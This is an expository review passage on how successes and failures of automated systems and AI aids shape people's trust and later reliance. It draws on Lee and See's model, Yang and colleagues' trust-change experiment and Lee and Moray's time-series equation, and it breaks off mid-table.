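# How the outcomes of past use change people's trust in automated systems and their later reliance on them

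## Trust, reliance and how each changes the other

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards technology that does part of their work. Automation here means anything that selects data, advises, decides or acts for someone, such as a pump controller, an autopilot, an AI assistant that suggests a diagnosis or an AI agent that books an appointment. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, borrowed the idea of trust from the psychology of human relationships. They thought it could help explain why people follow machines they should overrule and switch off machines that would have helped them.

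An operator running a milk pasteurisation plant illustrates most of the subject. A pump pushes the milk past a heater, and the operator can leave the pump on automatic control or run it by hand. The milk is under-heated if the pump runs too fast and burns if it runs too slowly. The operator makes this choice repeatedly and sees some of the results each time. A good shift on automatic tends to make the operator more likely to use it again. A ruined batch tends to make them less likely to, and may also leave them more watchful or less confident in their own manual control. Experimenters have been putting people in charge of similar simulated plants since around 1990.

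Relying on automation too much or too little can be expensive. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describe the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected their automated controllers and so reduced any benefit the controllers could have brought.

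### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The pump operator is uncertain whether the controller will cope with the next surge of milk, and is vulnerable because a spoiled batch goes on the operator's record. The operator would not need to trust the controller if it were perfectly predictable or if the milk were worthless.

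Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the pump on automatic or, where the automation only advises, following its advice. Much of the older literature did not separate trust from reliance. Some researchers defined trust as an expectation, some as a willingness to be vulnerable, and some as the state of being vulnerable. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* still finds that researchers do not always define or measure trust consistently. Lee and See clarify the distinction with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, with an intention in between.

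People's reliance on an automated system doesn't always match their trust in it. An operator who distrusts a controller may leave it on because alarms are sounding elsewhere or because a supervisor insists. Another may trust the controller and intend to use it, but lack the few seconds it takes to set up. Whether the controller is running is therefore not reliable evidence of whether the operator trusts it. What people say can even contradict what they do. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject automated aids than human ones, while saying that they preferred the automated aids.

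The same problem affects research on AI assistants. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points out that chat records show what users type next but little of what they believe or later decide. A user who doesn't ask a follow-up question may trust the answer, may have given up, or may have gone to check it elsewhere.

Reliance also comes in degrees, although Lee and See treat it as all or nothing, which they say keeps the discussion manageable. An operator who leaves the pump on automatic but reads the temperature gauge every ten seconds relies on the controller less than one who leaves it on automatic and goes to lunch.

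### Failures, bad outcomes and bad bets

An automation failure, in which the controller makes an error, often occurs together with a bad outcome, in which the milk spoils, but either can happen without the other. If the controller sets the wrong speed, the operator may notice, switch to manual and save the batch. The milk can also spoil while the controller holds the right speed, if the heater fails.

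The operator learns from either event through feedback, meaning any information about whether the automation was right or how the task ended. Researchers differ on whether they expect trust to follow the automation's correctness or the task's outcome. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) ties changes in trust to automation successes and failures. The older model of trust between colleagues, discussed below, ties them to whether things turned out well. For the operator who catches the error and saves the batch, the first approach predicts a loss of trust, while the second could easily predict no loss.

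Calibration is the match between trust and capability, where capability means how well the automation can do the job. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution, which is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent controller about as much as a mediocre one. Specificity, another of their terms, is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. For example, an operator may trust the controller in steady flow but not during a surge.

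Calibration concerns trust, which is an attitude. For behaviour, the field uses four terms that Parasuraman and Riley distinguished in 1997: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on it, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. Abuse is committed by designers and managers rather than operators, when they automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people left running it. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

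Misuse and disuse are best understood as judgments about a person's decision to use or not use automation, given what the automation can do. Lee and See blur this slightly when they describe misuse as the "failures that occur" when people rely inappropriately, since that wording encourages readers to look for a failure first. An example with invented numbers shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose the controller gets 95 batches in 100 right, the operator gets 85 right by hand, and nothing indicates in advance which batches will go wrong. Leaving the pump on automatic is then the better choice for every batch. Five batches will still spoil, but none of them is a case of misuse. An operator who runs all 100 by hand probably feels competent, but has disused the controller and produced about ten fewer good batches than it would have.

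If a sensor clogs and the controller's success rate drops to 60 in 100, leaving the pump on automatic becomes misuse, even on the 60 occasions when the milk comes out fine and even if the operator has not noticed the clog. Misuse need not be anyone's fault, and Lee and See's definition explicitly includes people who inadvertently violate the automation's assumptions. Lee and See also accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong result.

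Whether to use the controller also depends on the operator's own skill. An operator who got 98 batches right by hand would need another reason to use it, such as more urgent work elsewhere. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports the same point from research on AI advice, where appropriate trust depends on the human's likelihood of being correct as well as the AI's.

The operator doesn't know the figures 95 and 85 and has to judge the controller from batches that arrive one at a time. Two spoiled batches in a morning are only weak evidence against the controller, because a good controller will also produce them now and then.

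### Once round the loop

Lee and See's main contribution is a model in which trust affects reliance and reliance affects trust. At the pump it runs like this:

1. **Information.** The operator sees the gauges, remembers last week and hears what the night shift thinks. Lee and See sort such information into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). On the first day there is hardly any performance to go on, but the manual may be clear about purpose, so trust can start there.

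2. **Belief.** Out of this the operator forms beliefs, for instance that the controller handles gradual changes well and surges badly.

3. **Trust.** The beliefs feed an attitude. Deliberate reasoning plays some part in this, as do rules of thumb and comparisons with familiar kinds of machine. Lee and See think that feeling has the larger influence, and that it colours the reasoning more than the reasoning colours it.

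4. **Intention.** The operator weighs trust together with workload, the effort of setting up the controller, the perceived risk, and self-confidence, which is the operator's present belief in their own ability to do the job by hand.

5. **Reliance.** The operator leaves the pump on automatic or takes over, unless lack of time or a wrong setting gets in the way.

6. **New information.** The batch runs, the operator sees some of the result, and the next decision starts from there.

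Reliance also affects trust, because what operators see of an automated system depends on whether they use it. They can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump. An operator who switches to manual loses most of the evidence that could change their mind, and may never find out if the maintenance crew repairs the controller overnight. Lee and See contrast the pump controller with automation that marks possible targets on a screen, which a person can ignore and still check against the raw picture.

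Operators who trust a controller highly may monitor it less often and so miss some faults, and their trust can keep growing despite those faults. Whether trust is high or low, it affects what evidence operators see, and that evidence then supports the level of trust they already had. Lee and See suggest that this feedback can push people towards fully automatic or fully manual control, an idea that later authors have expressed in equations. Lee and See also report that trust and reliance have inertia, meaning that both change more slowly than the automation's capability, which they should follow.

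Lee and See assembled their model from many separate studies, each of which typically tested only one or two of its links. The diagram shows the order of the steps and the direction of each link but not its strength, which could be great in a simulated dairy and very small in a cockpit.

Recent work with AI supports the idea that reliance depends on what people believe about a system. In the controlled simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated tasks to an AI based on their subjective beliefs and confidence, not on its objective accuracy alone. They revised those beliefs only partly within a task and carried them over into the next one. Lee and See found a different pattern in the older literature on plant control, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.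 One plausible reason is that the pumps in a plant are visibly separate, whereas an AI assistant that has just failed at arithmetic is used for the next task under the same name.

### Two other versions of the idea

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had already described a similar loop between people who work together. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This is one step closer to action than the attitude Lee and See describe, but it is still distinct from action, because a person is exposed to risk only when they act. In their model, a person takes a risk if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. They also argue that people can cooperate without trust, for example when a powerful manager would punish a betrayal or when there is no alternative. Similarly, an operator may use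 automatic control without trusting it because a supervisor insists on it.

Mayer and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which outcomes affect later trust by changing how the trusted person is perceived. Suppose a manager gives an employee a task on which the manager's own standing depends. If the employee does it well, the manager thinks better of the employee's ability, benevolence or integrity, and those revised perceptions determine the level of trust next time. Mayer and colleagues disagree here with Boyle and Bonacich, who had earlier argued that outcomes affect trust directly. In the indirect account, the manager can attribute a poor result to lack of skill or lack of goodwill, and the consequences for trust may differ. These ideas were a proposition when they were published, and Mayer and colleagues listed the feedback loop among the things that still needed testing.

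The model needs some care when applied to machines, because Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. They say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather without trusting it. A pump controller is arguably more like the weather than like a colleague. Lee and See answer that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people tend to attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway.

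They also describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of the pump. Some delegated to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with a machine. The proposed explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that it stays with them when the partner is a machine. If that is right, trust and reliance may be more closely linked for automation than Mayer's model of colleagues suggests.

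Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. Learned trust comes from experience, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that it has an initial part, which a person brings to the first encounter with a system, and a dynamic part, which forms during use.

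Past outcomes with this controller therefore act mainly on the dynamic part of the operator's trust, while past outcomes with other controllers help to set the initial part. When the operator rates their trust in the controller, the rating reflects both parts, along with the operator's temperament and how their week has gone. A researcher cannot separate these influences from a single rating, but is more likely to do so with a series of ratings, because temperament stays roughly fixed while the dynamic part changes.

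The layered account differs from Lee and See's model in where it places self-confidence. *Trust in automated vehicles*, which applies the layers to driving, lists self-confidence among the things that situational trust depends on. Lee and See treat it as a separate influence, beside trust, on the intention to rely. The difference matters for an operator who has just burned a batch by hand and now leaves the pump on automatic. On the layered account, trust in the controller may have risen, while on Lee and See's account trust may be unchanged and self-confidence has dropped. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so only separate questions about trust and self-confidence could show which had changed. That is a good reason to keep the two apart, even though Yang and colleagues argue that they are probably not independent.

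### What counts as context

In Lee and See's model, context affects nearly every step, and two of its effects matter most here. First, workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and shortage of time determine whether an operator who trusts the controller actually relies on it. Second, bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade the automation's performance and make previously appropriate reliance inappropriate. An operator may miss this change and go on trusting the controller as before.

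Reputation has its effect earlier, when people form beliefs about a system. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warning signals, and gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. So one person's outcomes, or a rumour about them, can change how much another person relies on a system.

Authors use the word "context" to mean different things. Mayer and colleagues mainly mean the stakes, the balance of power, the level of perceived risk and the available alternatives. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) uses it for a set of nested surroundings, from the device in the user's hand to the culture they live in. A broader definition could also include the true capability of the automation, since that is external to the operator. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation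 in a Time Critical Task* describes Gao and Lee's model of reliance as depending on the capability of automatic control and the capability of manual control. The operator can observe neither directly and has to estimate both from the performance they see.

From here on, "context" means everything other than trust and the system's capability that affects the next decision to rely on the system: self-confidence, workload, perceived risk, habits of checking, skill, rules and reputation. We treat capability separately because otherwise we couldn't tell whether an operator stopped using a controller because it had got worse or because the shift had got busier.

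When an AI assistant remembers past exchanges, relying on it may change its capability as well as the user's opinion of it. Fabes and colleagues point out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the system at the five-hundredth exchange is meaningfully different from the one at the tenth. The pump controller, by contrast, works as well or as badly as it did before, whatever the operator thinks of it.

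## What a single success or failure does to trust

An operator who catches the controller's error and saves the batch of milk may lose less trust in the controller than one whose milk burns. To test this, a researcher needs to record after every task whether the person was right, whether the automation was right, how the task ended and how much the person trusts the automation. Most studies ask about trust only once, at the end. The experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* included all four measurements after every task.

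### Forty choices with a fallible aid

Yang and colleagues gave 75 adults a memory test. Each participant looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing what they knew about four famous people, a distraction that kept the test from being too easy. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they saw two pictures and picked the one they remembered. An automated aid then recommended the left or the right picture. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

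The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred. Because they chose between only two pictures, anyone who learned whether their final answer was correct could also work out whether the aid had been correct.

The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next, with the standard deviation (the spread between participants) in brackets.

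| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 (1.0) | 73 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 (1.3) | 71 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 (1.7) | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 (4.4) | 63 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 (4.2) | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 (4.6) | 63 |

Yang and colleagues left out two combinations that hardly ever occurred. After the aid had endorsed their answers, only one participant abandoned a wrong answer and only five abandoned a right one.

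### Why failures count for more

When the person was right both times, trust rose 1.2 points after the aid succeeded and fell 3.7 points after it failed. When the person was wrong both times, the rise was 1.6 points and the fall 4.2. Only the aid's correctness differed within each pair, so a failure moved trust roughly two and a half to three times as far as a success.

Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance, but their sessions included only one or two failures, which were bound to stand out. In this experiment's 70% group, the aid failed 12 times out of 40. The imbalance also appears among professionals using a tool for their own job. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists worked with an AI that recognises pills, and their trust changed by an average of 3.0 points after a correct prediction and 15.8 after a wrong one.

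The larger effect of a failure doesn't have to be a bias. Someone who expects an aid to be right three times in four learns much more from a failure than from a success. If a success is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, a success differs from the expected 0.75 by 0.25 and a failure by 0.75. If trust moves in proportion to that difference, a failure moves it three times as far as a success, which is about the ratio in the table.

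However, Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes in trust. If surprise fully explained those changes, each failure should have lowered trust more in the 90% group, whose members had the most reason to expect success. With 75 people split into three groups, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) offers a way to separate the effect of surprise from any extra weight that people give to failures. Its 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning, over 50 trials with feedback, how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time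 in every group, but it was overconfident in one group and underconfident in another.

Li and Steyvers then fitted a learning model in which a participant's baseline trust changes after each trial:

*new trust = old trust + learning rate × (result − expected result)*

The result is again 1 or 0, and the expected result is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, given its stated confidence. The term in brackets already accounts for surprise, so a difference in learning rates means that people gave one kind of result more weight than surprise explains. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate was 0.46 after failures and 0.29 after successes. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after failures and 0.51 after successes.

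People therefore don't always give failures more weight than successes. They seem to give more weight to whichever result best reveals how the AI is misleading them, which is failure when the AI seems more reliable than it is. This evidence is limited because Li and Steyvers inferred baseline trust from yes-or-no judgments instead of asking for ratings, and their participants had no answers of their own to compare with the AI's.

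People can give failures more weight than successes and still learn too little from both. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would have required.

### Bad endings and the person's own mistakes

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it happened to turn out badly. Yang and colleagues predicted that it would affect trust, and it did when the automation gave wrong advice. Among participants who had the right answer before receiving wrong advice, trust fell by 3.7 points when they ignored the advice and by 5.0 when they followed it and ended up wrong (p = 0.01). By analogy, the pump operator who saves the batch would still lose about three quarters as much trust as if the batch had been ruined. Trust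 depended mostly on whether the automation was right, and less on the outcome.

Yang and colleagues call this finding disconcerting, since the final result doesn't depend on the aid alone. But in their design, participants who started with the right answer and ended with the wrong one had always followed the aid's bad advice. The extra 1.3 points may be a penalty for misleading them, which is a more reasonable basis for judging an aid than bad luck. To separate the effect of bad advice from that of bad luck, an experimenter would have to make some outcomes fail by chance, as when the heater fails while the pump is running correctly.

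A similar problem affects a larger effect that Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, reported. They had 35 students pick out, from five drawings, the one that showed a given object in a rotated position. An AI then displayed the object it recognised in the drawing the student had picked, and the student could stand by the answer or reject it. Sometimes the student had picked wrongly and the AI misread the drawing as well:

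- If the AI saw some other wrong object, trust fell by only 0.8 points. Students went on to reject their mistaken answer 63% of the time.
- If the AI saw the correct object, and so reassured the student, trust fell by 7.0 points. Students rejected their mistake only 24% of the time.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in trust to outcome bias. However, an AI that mistakes one wrong object for another still gives the student a good reason to reject the answer. In pharmacies, which the researchers had in mind, the comparison would be between an AI that misnames the wrong pills but still flags them and one that approves them. A pharmacist could sensibly regard the approval as the worse failure even if someone caught the mistake before the pills left the counter.

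Good outcomes had no comparable effect in the Yang experiment. The researchers expected the aid's successes to raise trust more when the participant's final answer was right, but the gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points did not differ significantly (p = 0.29). They suggest the reason may be self-serving bias, the tendency to claim credit for good results and blame bad ones on something else. Participants whom the aid had just helped to reach the right answer would then have given it too little credit, to protect their self-esteem.

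That explanation came after the fact, and nobody asked the participants whom they credited. It also doesn't quite fit the table, where being rescued produced the largest gain. A simpler possibility is that people who had ignored good advice and turned out wrong also raised their opinion of the aid, which would narrow the gap even if self-esteem played no part.

The change in trust also depended on whether the person's own first attempt had been right. Psychologists call it a contrast effect when something seen just before or alongside shifts a judgment, as when an average job candidate looks better after two poor ones. When the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points among participants who had first been wrong and then accepted its advice, and by 1.2 points among those who had been right all along (p < 0.001). Yang and colleagues also predicted that a failure would reduce trust more when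 the person had been right unaided. Trust fell by 5.0 points when they had been right and 4.2 when they had not, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

Yang and colleagues treat the contrast effect as irrational, which seems too harsh. Advice that prevents a mistake is better evidence that an aid will help than advice that repeats what the person already knew. A picture that the participant got wrong was probably also harder, so a correct answer on it is stronger evidence of the aid's ability.

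### How often an aid must be right to keep its trust

The table allows a rough calculation, which is our own and not one that Yang and colleagues made. Take the trials on which the person was right throughout, so that a success adds 1.2 points and a failure removes 3.7. If the aid is right in a proportion *p* of trials, trust holds steady when

*1.2 × p = 3.7 × (1 − p)*

This gives *p* = 3.7 ÷ 4.9, or about 76%. Below that reliability, trust gradually falls. Yang and colleagues chose 70% as their lowest reliability because an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, had found that aids begin to improve performance at about that point. On these figures, an aid that is right 73% of the time could improve its users' results while its average trust rating fell. Users would not necessarily be wrong to trust it less, since their trust may have started too high.

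We can check this against the end-of-study ratings. Each participant's trust changed 39 times. Suppose everyone began at 70, close to their average score on a pre-study questionnaire about trust in machines in general.

| Aid right | Average change per trial | Trust the sum predicts at the end | Actual trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.27 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 80% | +0.22 | 79 | 73.8 |
| 90% | +0.71 | 98 | 81.6 |

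The sum puts the aids in the right order and is fairly close for the two less reliable ones, but it is 16 points too high for the best one. One reason is that the scale stops at 100, so people with high trust have little room to go higher. The sum also doesn't account for the way changes tend to shrink with repetition, as they did among the pharmacists.

The break-even point depends on which rows are used to calculate it, and drops to 72% with the figures for people who were wrong throughout. Participants also differed widely in how they reacted to failures. The average loss was 3.7 with a standard deviation of 4.4, which means that some participants hardly reacted. The measured level of trust also depends on how researchers ask. The 80% group scored 54 and 56 on two longer questionnaires given straight after the last trial, compared with almost 74 on the line.

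Yang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that people end up trusting a poor aid less because it fails more often, rather than because each failure lowers their trust more. They infer this from the three groups, in which reliability had no detectable effect on the size of each change in trust.

### Which failures do the most damage

Operators tolerate a failure more easily if they can predict it. Lee and See report that, in studies of simulated plants, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault that was always the same. An operator can correct for a pump controller that always runs 5% too fast by setting it 5% low, but has to constantly watch one that is sometimes 2% too fast and sometimes 2% too slow. Lee and See also note that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

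People may lose more trust in a system when it fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one, just as they would doubt that someone who can't add two and two is good at calculus. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* provides some evidence for this. In the experiment it describes, a system made a mistake about either a cryptocurrency, the harder task, or a stock. Trust after the mistake averaged 66.6 for the cryptocurrency and 63.2 for the stock. The name of the system mattered slightly more. Trust was 67.1 when the researchers called it an AI and 62.7 when they called it an algorithm.

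The question has become more pressing with generative AI, which can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The auction rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

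The average bid fell with the number of failures, from $0.27 after one to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams (average $0.23) and failures on hard ones (average $0.25; p = 0.16).

Bids also fell less than the tool's record justified. By our own arithmetic, a participant who took that record at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid $0.45 after one failure in ten, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. The actual bids fell by two or three cents at each step instead of ten. This looks like the cautious updating in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, although people may also have bid low because they doubted their own prompts.

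The result on difficulty had two exceptions. Easy failures lowered people's expectations of what AI could do for them more than hard ones did, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test). And among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

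Anthis and colleagues propose that people care less about whether a tool fails in a humanlike way than about whether they can tell where it will fail. In their experiment, a pattern of failing on simple tasks was as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complicated ones. If the proposal is right, failures on simple tasks should reduce trust more when the pattern is hard to notice. That would fit the older finding about constant and erratic pump faults, but nobody has yet run the experiment that Anthis and colleagues suggest, which would vary how noticeable the patterns are.

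The studies may also disagree partly because they used different measures. Those that found an effect of difficulty mostly asked people for a rating or an estimate, while Anthis and colleagues asked them to commit money. A tool's failure on an easy task could lower someone's opinion of it without changing what they would pay to use it.

### What people expected beforehand

An operator who believes that a controller never errs must revise their view more after its first error than one who expected a few errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", in which users expect flawless performance and treat any lapse as proof that the system is fundamentally inadequate. In its strongest form, this schema leads people to stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

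How a system presents itself can change these expectations from one case to the next. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists' trust changed more from trial to trial, and depended less on their earlier ratings, when the AI displayed its uncertainty. The role people assign to a system also affects their trust. Trust generally fell when the AI rejected a correctly filled bottle, but one pharmacist lost less trust because "AI should be there as a cautionary tool".

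People also react to advice that merely looks wrong to them. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants gave much lower trust ratings to incorrect recommendations than to correct ones before receiving any feedback on them. It is harder to establish whether an apparent error affects how people treat the next piece of advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which an AI contradicted something a participant was already nearly certain of and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next task, these participants changed their estimate in response to the AI 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases.

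Most of that gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for the participant, the round and what the next task involved. The remaining gap was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant. Most people who ignored the AI after an apparent blunder would have ignored it anyway. Comparisons within the same person, like those in the Yang experiment, are less affected by such differences between people.

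### Who gets the credit and the blame

When a person and an automated system work on a task together, someone watching has to decide which of them to credit or blame for the result. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this from a client's point of view. Their 157 participants played students planning a semester with a human advisor. In some sessions, the advisor failed to notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. The advisor then found the problem by checking a rule book or asking an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the session flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

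Participants trusted the advisor less after an error, even though the error did no lasting harm. Without any AI, average trust in the advisor was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no error and 63.9 when there was one. When the advisor asked an AI to check, the figures were 83.3 and 67.3. The somewhat smaller drop with the AI is suggestive, but the difference was not significant. Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had corrected the advisor's error as when there had been no error to correct.

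This result does not necessarily conflict with the contrast effect, even though the AI was right where a human had been wrong, because Kim, Daneshi and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as the one in the Yang experiment. That effect was only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, and Yang and colleagues could detect it because they compared many ratings from the same people. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues had one set of ratings from each of the 109 people who saw an AI. Their AI was also never wrong and gave no sign of how sure it was, so participants had little to judge it by. The researchers infer that people held the advisor responsible, but they did not ask about responsibility directly.

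*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), by the same team, repeated the design with higher stakes. In it, 166 people imagined themselves as patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. The technician made either two errors or none, and always finished with a good scan. Across this study and the advising study combined, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, but trust in the AI again did not change significantly.

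In medicine only, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when an AI monitored the scan automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when the technician worked from a reference book (4.6) or asked the AI for help (5.0). The researchers can't say why, but patients may see constant monitoring as a sign of a well-run clinic and a request for help as a sign of doubt. There was no sign that participants gave the AI credit for the errors it caught.

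## How trust builds up and recovers over many outcomes

The pump operator runs hundreds of batches, and each one adds a little evidence about the controller. After a failure, the drop in trust and the time it takes to recover depend on the controller's earlier record and how the operator uses that record. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed one of the first mathematical accounts of this in 1992, and later modellers still compare their work with it.

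### Faults in a juice plant

Participants in Lee and Moray's study operated a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. On some trials the pump did not deliver the amount it was set to. If an operator asked for 14 units, the amount delivered varied at random and was off by 15, 20, 30 or 35% on average, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), which adapted the model for fighter pilots.

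Lee and Moray first tried to predict each rating from the current fault and the plant's current output. That left out the past entirely, so they then fitted a time-series model, in which earlier trust, performance and faults also count. With the coefficients multiplied out and rounded, it is:

*trust = 0.57 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.74 × fault + 0.30 × previous fault*

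Performance runs from 0 to 100. The fault term is 0 for a healthy pump and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for the four sizes of fault.

The first coefficient gives trust its inertia. If something pushes trust away from its usual level, 57% of the change remains after one trial, 32% after two and 19% after three. The time constant, which is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, is about 1.8 trials. The loss from a fault fades somewhat faster because the term for the previous fault has a plus sign.

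We can run the equation on an invented case in which performance stays at 85 until a 30% fault cuts it to 65, either for one trial or permanently.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 1 (fault appears) | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Many trials later | 9.7 | 4.3 |

After a brief fault, trust recovers most of the loss on the next trial and the rest over several more. With a persistent fault, trust keeps falling for a while even though the pump is getting no worse. This agrees with Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reported that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. When an operator's trust lags like this, it is slightly too high just after a pump breaks and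 slightly too low just after it is repaired.

Going back two trials instead of one did not improve the fit, and Moray concluded that people in this experiment used no more than "one back". Earlier trials could still affect their trust, because the previous trust rating already reflected them.

Raeth and Reising thought that pilots would differ in how much history they use. They replaced the previous values with weighted averages over many past moments, giving experienced pilots a long memory that fades gradually and inexperienced pilots a short one. In a simulated mission with seven failures, the experienced pilot's trust fell to 19% of the maximum and the novice's to 14%, but the experienced pilot's trust took 17 minutes longer to return to 90%. These results follow from the model's assumptions rather than from observations of pilots, but they show that a long memory slows recovery as well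 as loss.

According to the review, the 1992 equation treats trust as a simple sum of these parts without justification, and it applies only if performance and faults are defined as they were in that one plant. With no faults and perfect performance, the equation also predicts that trust will settle at 11.4, above the scale's maximum of 10.

### Counting and smoothing

Two simpler rules use only a list of successes and failures. Both treat trust as the operator's estimate of how likely the automation is to be right next time.

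Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the operator keeps a running count. The name combines the Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a probability, with the Bernoulli trial, an event that can go only two ways. The operator begins with a prior belief, held as firmly as if they had already watched *S* trials, and adds the real trials to it:

*new trust = (S × prior + successes) ÷ (S + trials)*

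Suppose the operator expects the controller to get 80% of batches right and *S* is 10, which is like having seen eight good batches out of ten. One failure makes it eight out of eleven, so trust drops to 0.727. Four successes then make it twelve out of fifteen, which brings trust back to 0.80. It takes exactly four because one failure in five matches the failure rate the operator expected.

If the operator counts a failure three times, trust drops to 8/13, or 0.615, and needs 12 successes to recover. In general, the number of successes needed is the weight of the failure multiplied by *trust ÷ (1 − trust)*, where *trust* is the level before the failure. At a trust of 0.95, this is 19 successes for a failure counted once and 57 for one counted three times. A stronger prior (a larger *S*) makes trust fall less after a failure but doesn't change the number of successes needed for full recovery.

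The other rule, exponential smoothing, is essentially the learning rule that Li and Steyvers fitted, rearranged:

*new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × latest evidence*

The latest evidence is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *s* is the learning rate. Lee and Moray's equation is of the same type, since it also keeps a fixed share of the old trust at every step.

With *s* at one eleventh, smoothing gives the same first drop as counting, from 0.80 to 0.727. The two rules then drift apart.

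| Starting from trust of 0.80 | Counting | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 0.73 | 0.73 |
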